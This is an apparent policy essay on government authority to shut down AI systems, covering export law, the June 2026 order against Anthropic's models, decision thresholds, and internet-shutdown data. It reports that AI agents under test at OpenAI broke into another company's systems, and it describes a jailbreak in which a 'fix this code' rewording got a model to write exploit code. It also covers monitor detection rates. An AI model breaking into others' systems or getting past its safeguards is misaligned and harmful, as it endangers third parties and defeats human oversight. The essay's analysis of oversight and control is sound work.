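# Giving Governments the Power to Shut Down AI Systems: Overreach, Late Intervention and the Safeguards Against Both

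## What a shutdown power is and the two ways it can fail

A shutdown power over artificial intelligence (AI) is a public body's legal authority to order a company to stop, suspend, slow or restrict an AI system. Politicians and journalists usually call it a "kill switch", a name that doesn't distinguish the authority to give the order from the machinery that carries it out. Comparable powers are old, and *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces them through chemical plants, railways and the grounding of aircraft.

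The question became practical for AI in 2026. In June, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using two of its Claude models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Later that month, members of both parties in the US House introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917, which would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown. The Indian Express reported in *What is a kill switch, and why is it hard to build* (2026) that the bill had stalled by 20 September.

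Officials with the power to shut down AI systems may use it too widely, or against a company they dislike, but without that power they may act too late or never.

### How a hosted model runs and how it stops

A modern AI model is a neural network that stores what it has learned in a very large set of numbers called weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, developers train a model for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, adjusting the weights to improve its output. The trained weights are files that a computer can copy like any others. Running the finished model to get an answer or an action is called inference.

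Most leading models are hosted. The developer keeps the weights on servers it owns or rents, and customers use the model through a website or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The model runs in a data centre and only its output reaches the customer, so the developer still controls the model after release. It can block a user, cap the number of requests, filter certain outputs or withdraw the model from everyone. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes these measures, among others, for companies facing an emergency.

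Shutting down an AI system is harder than unplugging a machine. The most capable systems run across many machines at once, as Axios points out in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*, and data centres have backup systems that keep work going through an outage. Agents, which carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision, complicate a shutdown further. The model inside an agent only produces output, and an ordinary program around it acts on that output, for example by sending an email when the model requests it. Perez considers that program a good place to intervene, because revoking a password or cutting a connection works whatever the model produces. But tasks already scheduled and instructions already sent remain in effect after the halt, and someone has to find and cancel each of them.

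The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with enough computing power can run a copy. Requests to these copies don't pass through the developer's servers, so the developer can't refuse them. O'Brien and colleagues left such models out of their scheme because its restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that the safeguards on published weights are relatively easy to remove and that the risks spread irreversibly across borders. A government can still order a company to stop hosting a copy for others. Copies on private machines are harder to stop, because, as Mondaq notes in *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence*, doing so takes remote access to the device and a user who has not disabled the shutdown mechanism. Stolen or leaked weights create the same problem, and in either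 case a government can stop the model completely only before the weights get out.

### Capability and power

A shutdown power is the legal authority to require someone to use a shutdown capability, which is the technical means to stop a system. A company may have the capability when no official has the power, and this is roughly the situation for most AI systems in the United States.

OpenAI's procedure after the Hugging Face incident is an example of capability alone, since no public body takes part. According to Axios, an AI monitor alerts staff when an agent appears to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Perez finds that no American law written for AI grants a power to halt a running system; the June order against Anthropic was an export-control measure. Article 14 of the EU AI Act has a similar gap. It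 requires that the person overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or similar means, but does not specify who may order the interruption or on what evidence.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* separates the ability to shut down an AI system from the power to order a shutdown. Subsection (b) would require large providers to maintain the means to stop inference, end or suspend users' access and shut the system down. Subsection (c) would authorize the Secretary of Homeland Security to order those steps. Congress could pass either without the other. Companies would still make every decision if only subsection (b) passed. With only subsection (c), the Secretary might issue orders that nobody can carry out as written. Something close to this second problem happened in June, when Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality and withdrew both models from everyone.

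The developer does not always have the technical ability to shut down an AI system. Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026), in *AI Kill Switches*, use the term "intervention owner" for whoever has technical control at a given point, which may be a cloud company or a network operator. An order sent to the wrong owner will not shut the system down.

There is some evidence on whether legal authority or technical means is usually missing. Perez had two language models from rival laboratories classify some 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80 per cent of them, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible but did not happen, the problem in cases such as deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scoring was mostly that no one had clear legal authority to intervene. With vehicles and robots, the technical means were mostly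 missing. The 80 per cent figure calls for caution, because a collection of harms leaves out cases in which an early stop prevented the harm, and whether a stop was possible is a judgement about what might have happened. The contrast between the two groups is more useful for drafting a law, because it suggests that a new legal power would help most where the technical means already exist, and much less where they do not.

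### Overreach and under-control

Overreach is an order that is unjustified, wider than the danger requires, or given for an improper purpose. Under-control is when a government gives no order, or gives one that is late or ineffective, even though a system is causing serious harm or is about to. Both can happen in the same case, as when an agency hesitates for a week and then panics and cuts off every customer.

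Perez shows that even an escalator's stop button has both problems, because making it easier to find in an emergency also makes it easier to misuse. In February 2026 a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders walked past for more than twenty minutes, and none of them pressed the marked button. He died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once kept quiet about its buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and riders would fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider was strangled when their clothing caught in an escalator.

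AI policy has the same problem, with less visible evidence to go on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it the "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may impose measures that are ineffective or harmful, while those that wait for conclusive proof may leave people exposed in the meantime.

### When an order is worth giving

A simple rule from decision theory makes the choice explicit. Forecasters use the same reasoning to decide when a frost warning justifies the expense of protecting a crop. Let p be the probability that the system will cause serious harm if nobody intervenes, H the size of that harm, r the share of it that the order would prevent, and C the cost of the order. The order prevents an expected harm of p × r × H, and it is worth giving when

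p × r × H > C.

Dividing both sides by rH gives the threshold, the lowest probability that justifies the order:

p > C/(rH).

C is easy to underestimate. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown can break the applications that other firms have built on a model, that in certain industries this could lead to deaths, and that this dependence grows as more users adopt the model. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio says that an order given "too aggressively or without clear standards" could itself cause economic harm. r is rarely 1, because an attacker may switch to another model and an agent may have done part of its damage before the order arrives.

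Suppose, using invented numbers, the harm would be $10 billion and an order would prevent half of it, so rH is $5 billion. A full suspension of the model costs $350 million, so its threshold is 350/5,000, or 7 per cent. A narrow restriction, say on one dangerous function, costs $35 million, so its threshold is 0.7 per cent if it prevents the same half of the harm.

The chance that an alarm signals a real danger depends on how rare real dangers are as well as on how good the alarm is. Suppose 1 suspicious episode in 1,000 is a real danger, and the alarm catches 95 per cent of the real ones and wrongly flags 2 per cent of the rest. Out of 100,000 episodes, 100 are real and the alarm flags 95 of them, but it also flags 1,998 of the 99,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of the 2,093 flags are real, which is about 4.5 per cent, though many people would guess something near 95 per cent.

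At 4.5 per cent the narrow restriction is worth ordering and the full suspension is not. The result holds only as long as the narrow order works well enough:

| Order (all figures invented; H = $10 billion) | Cost C | Share prevented r | Threshold C/(rH) | Worth giving at 4.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full suspension | $350 million | 0.5 | 7% | No |
| Narrow restriction, equally effective | $35 million | 0.5 | 0.7% | Yes |
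| Narrow restriction, less effective | $35 million | 0.1 | 3.5% | Yes |
| Narrow restriction, barely effective | $35 million | 0.05 | 7% | No |

The narrow order breaks even at an r of about 0.08, and below that it costs more than it saves. A weaker narrow order also changes how it compares with the full suspension. If the narrow order prevents a tenth of the harm and the full suspension prevents half, the full suspension becomes the better choice once p passes about 7.9 per cent.

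Real alarms may be much worse than the one in the example. Anthropic tested its monitoring for Claude Opus 4.6 on 40 simulated attacks, each over ten trials. Axios reports that the monitoring never caught half of the attacks and caught only 8 every time. Because the attacks were built for the test, these results do not show how often the monitoring would catch ordinary misbehaviour. But if the alarm in the example missed half of the real dangers and raised as many false flags as before, about 2.4 per cent of its flags would be real.

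### Trading errors and reducing them

A government worried about overreach can demand stronger evidence before anyone acts. Suppose a stricter alarm wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless episodes instead of 2 per cent, but catches 80 per cent of dangerous ones instead of 95 per cent. False alarms drop from 1,998 to about 500, and missed dangers rise from 5 to 20. Loosening the alarm has the opposite effect. No setting avoids this trade-off, and much of the argument over where to set a trigger is about it.

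Other changes can reduce both errors. The most obvious is better evidence. An alarm that catches 98 per cent of dangers and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of harmless systems makes fewer errors of both kinds. Narrower orders also help, because a lower C justifies acting on weaker signs and because a mistake then hurts fewer people. Feldgoise and colleagues ask which intervention, or combination of interventions, would halt the incident with the least disruption.

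Quick reversal reduces the cost of a mistaken order. Suppose that the full suspension costs $50 million a day for seven days, and that a reviewer can recognise a false alarm and lift the order after one day. A mistaken order then costs $50 million instead of $350 million, and the threshold for the full suspension falls from 7 per cent to about 1.1 per cent, so the 4.5 per cent alarm would justify it. This assumes that customers recover as soon as service returns, which some will not, and that the reviewer does not mistake a real danger for a false alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute rule applies the same reasoning on a small scale. A brief pause inside a company costs little, so staff pause unless they can show that they need not.

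### Error and abuse

The formula describes an official who wants to minimise harm and may be wrong about the facts. An official who wants to punish a company or silence its users may order a shutdown in order to cause the damage in C.

Some of the remedies for error then work less well, and one may even help the abuser. An order against a single account costs the economy almost nothing, so it passes the test on very thin evidence, even though an official with a grudge may want exactly that order. The *AI Kill Switch Act* would let the Secretary, after a qualifying incident, order the suspension of a user whom the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking a service's terms. An official can also inflate H. If the official claims that $10 trillion is at stake, the threshold for the $350 million suspension falls to 0.007 per cent, or about 1 in 14,000, and hardly anyone could prove that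 the risk is lower.

Safeguards against abuse must therefore constrain the person giving the order. London's railway byelaws offer a modest example, a fine for anyone who activates an emergency system "without reasonable cause". Perez notes that penalties work poorly for escalator stop buttons, because anyone present can press one and it may be impossible to find out who did. A government shutdown order can avoid this problem if the law requires a named official to sign it and state the grounds, and lets someone outside that official's control test those grounds.

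## What governments can already do: the June 2026 order against Anthropic

Anyone drafting a shutdown power should first ask what existing law allows. The US government has already used export-control law to get AI models withdrawn. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order by letter, and within about five hours the company had withdrawn its two newest and most capable models from all customers worldwide. Congress wrote that law to govern what American companies send abroad, and lawyers dispute whether it covers people who use a model over the internet. A lawsuit over the order ended before any judge ruled on the question.

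### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both ran on the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for the general public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that appear to seek help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme. The US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

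Researchers at Amazon reported a jailbreak, or a way round a model's safeguards, in Fable 5. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy added that he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, including those of other laboratories.

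*Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) quotes a White House official who said they ran Amazon's findings past the National Security Agency and felt they had "proof". Accounts of the next day differ. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official says the government spent hours in talks early on Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. An Anthropic source describes a 1 p.m. call that gave the company 90 minutes to take down both models because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Officials say Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for more time and information and did not commit to withdrawing the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision".

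Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Bloomberg saw a copy, and News Times published Bloomberg's report as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick required Anthropic to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person, wherever that person was, "until further notice". He threatened criminal and civil penalties if Anthropic did not comply, and did not explain why the restriction was necessary.

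The letter did not order a general shutdown, as CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out. But it covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The law firm Steptoe notes that to keep the models available, Anthropic would have needed licences covering all the foreign nationals who used them. The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. By about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable 5. This outcome matched what officials had demanded by telephone that afternoon, although the letter required less. Nothing public shows whether Lutnick expected it.

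This sequence explains some of the confusion over whether a written order existed. The first demand was oral, but the order itself was a signed letter. The government also gave its evidence orally, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), issued that evening. Outsiders could not read the letter until Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

### Restoration and its terms

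Anthropic's staff held online meetings with officials over the following days and went to the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), which allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex without a licence. Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* puts their number at around 100. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* notes that Lutnick did not mention Fable 5. Mythos 5, the model with fewer safeguards, therefore returned first, to a vetted list of users, while Fable 5, the public version in which Amazon had reported the flaw, remained unavailable.

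The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, rounds the outage down to two weeks, while S&P Global (2026) describes about two and a half weeks of negotiations. Going by the dates, the public went without Fable 5 for more than 18 days, after three days of access. The first Mythos 5 users waited 14 days. Both figures are relevant to setting a deadline for appeals.

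Before the controls came off, Anthropic trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding. In addition the company made four commitments:

- to give government testers early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards on them;
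- to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse;
- to provide staff and computing power for joint research;
- to work towards a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

It is unclear how many of these the government required. David Sacks, a presidential adviser and formerly the administration's AI czar, had said that the administration wanted the restriction lifted once Anthropic patched the jailbreak, Tom's Hardware reported, and the new classifier alone would meet that condition. Lutnick's letter of 26 June refers to a wider commitment on "protocols and standards and releases" without elaborating. When the controls ended, Lutnick announced that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Approval was not supposed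 to be necessary, because an executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary review of new frontier models. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, points out in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the White House had also disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

### How an export rule became a shutdown power

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict the export of civilian technology that has military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. A new rule normally goes through public notice and comment. BIS can avoid that delay with an "is informed" letter, which confidentially tells one company that it needs a licence for a certain kind of transaction, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains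 that Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop chips and chipmaking equipment from reaching particular customers in China. Commerce had never used one as broadly as it did against Anthropic.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. The first, section 744.22(b) of the regulations, allows BIS to require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a military-intelligence use or user. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this an odd choice, because the section concerns a defined set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered nationals of every country. Lutnick also did not identify the military-intelligence use that the models would serve. The second provision, section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, is part of the 2018 act and permits interim controls on emerging technology essential to national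 security.

These provisions cover exports, which the regulations define to include both sending an item out of the country and releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Lawyers call the second kind a "deemed export", and it counts as an export to that person's home country. A foreign person is, roughly, anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or a company incorporated outside the United States. For example, giving a controlled model's weights to a Canadian engineer at Anthropic in San Francisco who is on a work visa counts as exporting them to Canada.

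In a letter of 18 June, four House members from both parties asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that section 4817(b)(2)(B) requires before the government identifies an emerging technology to control (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They also asked for the technical evaluations, the criteria for lifting the order and the name of whoever would decide. At a House hearing in July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, said that no interagency review had taken place and that none was necessary. He said that the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but that an "is informed" letter does not require their formal approval. His answer, as S&P Global reports it, did not address the separate process in section 4817.

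If Kessler is right, the Commerce Department can issue such an order without public notice, a hearing or another department's agreement. The order doesn't need an end date either. Lutnick's order was to last until a later letter revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

### Is using a hosted model an export?

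The legality of the order depends largely on what Anthropic exports, if anything, when its model answers a question from someone in Toronto. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers whether the export could be the model's weights, its outputs or access to the running model.

The weights are the clearest case, because they are the technology itself. But they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect its foreign employees but not its ordinary customers. Rozenshtein, a law professor, warns that the control might keep out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw.

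Some outputs might also qualify. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and software for cyberattacks can be such an item. An answer that explained how to build that software would then itself be an export. This theory could support an order against particular kinds of answer, but the Harvard essay argues that it fits the June order badly, because Lutnick restricted the two models as a whole and did not name any controlled item that their answers would help someone build.

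The order cut off access, which is what the government has the weakest legal case for controlling. Export controls have not traditionally applied to foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend them to foreign remote access to controlled technology. This suggests that many members thought existing law fell short, though legislators also pass bills to remove doubt. The Harvard essay cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not one either, because it does not reveal the underlying technology. BIS also treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Similarly, a Fable 5 user never sees the model's weights, architecture or source code.

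Commerce could reply that enough of a model's answers amount to a copy of it. In distillation, a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic has often complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do this. The Harvard essay responds that the deemed-export rule leaves out object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, even though an engineer can laboriously work back from it to the source code. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, giving someone access to a model should not count as a release just because they could distill it. The comparison is weaker if distilling a model is much easier than reverse-engineering a program.

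Rozenshtein and the Harvard essay both find it far from clear that remote use of a model is an export, so they disagree less than their wording suggests. The essay calls the order's backing "novel and uncertain", while Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible". He was writing on 15 June, before the letter became public, and was contrasting the order with the Pentagon's earlier attempt to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which he thought legally dubious.

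Other existing powers do not easily fill the gap. BIS could in principle add a model to its standing list of controlled items, but in May 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the Biden-era rule containing the entry that would have covered model weights. The Treasury's sanctions powers under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act reach further in one respect, since sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services. But the Act forbids controls on "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and has no direct equivalent of the "is informed" letter.

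Even if a court accepted Commerce's reading, export law would work poorly as a general shutdown power. It governs who may receive a technology and does not require anyone to stop running it. If Anthropic had been able to verify its users' nationality, Americans could have kept using both models throughout June. An out-of-control agent on the company's own servers could also have kept running, as long as no foreign person had access to it.

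### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an American company in San Jose that makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June in the federal court in Washington. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion's developers included Canadians working in Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that Legion claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, asked the court to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that the complaint in *Legion Legaltech, Corp. v. United States* argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act and that Legion had a contractual right to use Fable 5. The complaint also argued that the model and its answers were informational materials.

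Legion dropped the case after access returned. *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), a 31 July notice from Legion's law firm, Spencer Fane, quotes one of the firm's lawyers as saying that the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question or on whether access is an export. The blogger Zvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #3*, thought that Anthropic could not challenge the order but would plausibly have won if it had. The next company to receive such a letter will face the same legal uncertainty, with criminal penalties if it guesses wrong.

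Companies have reason to avoid testing the government's powers. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow the path laid out in the June executive order. That path is formally voluntary. Four days before the controls ended, and after conversations with government officials, OpenAI said it would at first release three GPT-5.6 models only to selected partners.

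### What defenders and foreign users lost

Much of the protest came from people who protect computer systems. More than 80 security leaders, led by Alex Stamos, asked Lutnick to lift the controls. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and signed an open letter to him, argued that defence improves when defenders find the same bugs as attackers and fix them faster. Krikorian reports that the team behind the Firefox browser used an earlier model, Mythos Preview, to find 271 bugs that it fixed in a single release. By late May Anthropic had disclosed 1,596 flaws across 281 open-source projects, of which 97 had patches. These figures show the value of such models before the order, but no one has published the count needed to measure the outage's damage, which is the number of flaws that went unfound or unrepaired in June because of it.

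The critics' claim that the order denied attackers little, because comparable capability already existed elsewhere, is also in tension with their claim that it deprived defenders of tools they badly needed. To the extent that other models were good substitutes, defenders could use them too, and Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.8 stayed available throughout. Defenders lost the most where Mythos 5 was better than its rivals, which is also where keeping it from attackers would have done the most good.

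Some of the users cut off had no plausible connection to the danger. The NSA, which had helped check the evidence, lost access to the latest Mythos model while using it. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the two models while evaluating them. The European Commission warned that the controls "should not be discriminatory". Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, who wrote that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". CEPA, a policy institute, said allies should learn from the order that Washington can withdraw access to American AI unilaterally and with immediate effect. If foreign governments act on that lesson, the loss of trust may last years longer than the outage.

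### Two accounts of the flaw

Both sides agree that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do something its safeguards should have blocked. According to CEPA, the researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Claude Opus open-source code with known vulnerabilities, along with code in which they had planted flaws, and asked the models to review it all for security problems. Fable 5 refused, and the researchers then asked the models to "fix this code". Anthropic says Fable 5 identified several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

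Sacks gave the government's account on X the day after the order. He said that a trusted partner of both the company and the government had found a jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that "Dario refused" (quoted in New Kerala, 2026). He added that Anthropic had itself promoted Mythos as a cyberweapon, so it could hardly call a way to operate such a weapon a minor matter. Senior officials described the controls as a last resort, and Fortune reports that Sacks denied any link to the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Kessler later denied that the order was based on a phone call and said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks.

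Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor. It tested other models and found that less capable ones, including Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, down to the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit. Anthropic published these results on 30 June. Its 12 June statement had not mentioned the exploit code. The company had an obvious interest in the result, though anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison. Moussouris, who read the report at Anthropic's request, also found little danger in it. CyberScoop reports that other security experts saw no proof that anyone had reached the new capabilities officials feared.

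Another explanation, unrelated to Amazon, comes from Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, which reported a concern that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, cautions that this rests on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised it. Still, this concern would explain better than a jailbreak why the order targeted foreigners. A ban on foreigners is a natural way to stop a foreign power from copying the model, but an odd way to deal with a faulty safeguard, since an American criminal can type "fix this code" as easily as a foreign one.

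Anthropic's and Sacks's accounts of the events of 12 June may both be partly true, although Krikorian writes that the two accounts cannot both be true. If Amodei asked for more time and information, as officials themselves recall, Sacks could call that a refusal and Anthropic could call it a reasonable reply to an ultimatum without details. The new classifier shows that Anthropic could fix the behaviour in under three weeks, but not what the company would have done if the government had handed over the evidence and waited.

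The more basic disagreement is over how much danger the order removed. In the rule p × r × H > C, Anthropic's tests are an argument that r was close to zero, since an attacker could have found the same flaws with another model. Sacks's talk of a cyberweapon is an argument about H. Hoefer explains why a government might not accept Anthropic's argument even if the tests were sound: once a dangerous capability has spread, nobody can undo that, and waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late. But this reasoning could justify restricting almost any frontier model, and Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to apply similar controls to other models with comparable cyber capabilities.

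Later events do not settle whether the order was a mistake. The government lifted it after a fix, as it would have done if the danger had been real, but also if it wanted to back out of a mistake without embarrassment. Anthropic says that the government's own testers, at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were "extraordinarily strong", but this is the company's account of their opinion. Kessler named the same centre as the part of Commerce that assesses models.

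Outsiders cannot judge whether the order was an error because the government has not published the evidence they would need, which includes the Amazon report, the NSA's check of it, the government's evaluation and a record of the calls on 12 June. Zvi saw no real jailbreak in the Amazon research but still thought Anthropic should have complied. He held that the White House must be able to demand a model's withdrawal for good reason, and that it should get some deference in an emergency. Two days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for the government to have the power to block dangerous models.

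## How a shutdown power can be turned to censorship or political pressure

Officials can misuse a shutdown power by ordering a system off because they object to its answers or want to hurt the company that runs it. They can also get their way just by threatening a shutdown. The United States has no shutdown law written for AI, so most of the evidence comes from related cases: internet blackouts, a Pentagon procurement dispute and a senator's complaint to Google.

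### Internet shutdowns

Access Now, a digital-rights organisation, has counted internet shutdowns since 2016. Its latest annual report, *Rising Repression Meets Global Resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), recorded at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries during 2025, up from 304 in 2024 and 289 in 2023. Myanmar (95) and India (65) accounted for just over half. Pakistan had 20, Russia 19 and Iran 11.

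War was the most common setting, with 125 shutdowns in 14 countries. Another 64, in 19 countries, came during protests or political instability. Outside India, where the law requires officials to publish their orders, authorities acknowledged only a third of these. When they did, they cited national security or public safety, although most of the protests were against the government or came from opposition parties. Twelve shutdowns in eight countries accompanied elections, and half of those also count as protest shutdowns. Officials described some of the election shutdowns as precautionary, while Rosson and Anthonio believe incumbents wanted to silence dissent and hide irregularities.

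School exams led to 11 more shutdowns, in six countries including Iraq, Syria and Algeria. The stated reason, to stop cheating, is probably the real one. These cases suggest that officials with no political motive may still cut off a whole country for a minor purpose once they have the means.

Access Now combines technical measurements with news reports and personal accounts, so it misses shutdowns that nobody reported, and it revises earlier years as evidence comes in. It counts blocks on single platforms and deliberate slowdowns as well as blackouts. It counts each exam period as one shutdown, so Iraq's six exam shutdowns included 36 nationwide cuts. The total also includes attacks on telecoms equipment and 18 shutdowns that outsiders imposed across a border, neither of which shows how governments use legal powers at home. Access Now campaigns against shutdowns and considers none acceptable.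 The Internet Society (2026), using its own data for 2019 to 2025, ranks countries by days under a shutdown and puts China first, though China has only two entries in Access Now's list for 2025. It also warns that deliberate disruptions are getting harder to identify.

An AI shutdown would work much like an internet shutdown. Most people reach the internet through a few telecoms companies, and most users of frontier models reach them through a few developers, so an official needs only those companies to comply. In May 2025, six carriers cut off users in Tripoli during protests against the Libyan government. Even throttling, one of the gentler steps in the *AI Kill Switch Act*, can block most use of a service. Togo's authorities slowed the internet from 9 a.m. to midnight every day for two months after protests in June 2025, which made it nearly useless while people were awake.

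A network blackout cuts people off from their families, the news and emergency help, while someone who loses one chatbot can usually turn to another. A government may also have better reasons to stop an AI system than a mobile network, because AI systems can break into other companies' computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. A count of shutdowns cannot show how often governments hold back, because it leaves out those that have the power and never use it.

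AI would be easier to censor than a network in one respect, because the censorship would be harder to detect. Outside observers can detect a network outage by measuring traffic, but if an official got a company to filter one subject out of a model's answers, users would see only a refusal, and models refuse many requests for other reasons. At least one government has already openly restricted a chatbot's answers. In July 2025 a Turkish court blocked some of the output of Grok, xAI's chatbot, after the authorities said it had insulted President Erdoğan.

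### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

In March 2026 the US Defense Department designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk". This was a procurement measure, and Claude kept running for other customers. But the designation is the best-documented American case of officials using a national-security power against an AI company that had publicly disagreed with them.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the dispute began in autumn 2025, when the department asked Anthropic to remove its restrictions on military use of Claude and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. On 24 February Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply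 chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. He was therefore threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as an essential supplier.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day President Trump called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and told every federal agency to stop using its technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to defence.

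The formal designation followed on 3 March. Its only justification was a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated the day before. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation, and wrote that the risk had grown because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". On 4 March he emailed Amodei that they were "very close" on the contract they were still negotiating.

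Hegseth used two statutes, and Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that it had to challenge his use of each in a separate court. It challenged his use of section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code before Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco, and his use of section 4713 of title 41 before the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Statute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
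| 26 March | District court, San Francisco | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Blocks the designation for the time being |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| 27 August | District court, San Francisco | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | Finds the designation unlawful |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | 41 U.S.C. 4713 | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |

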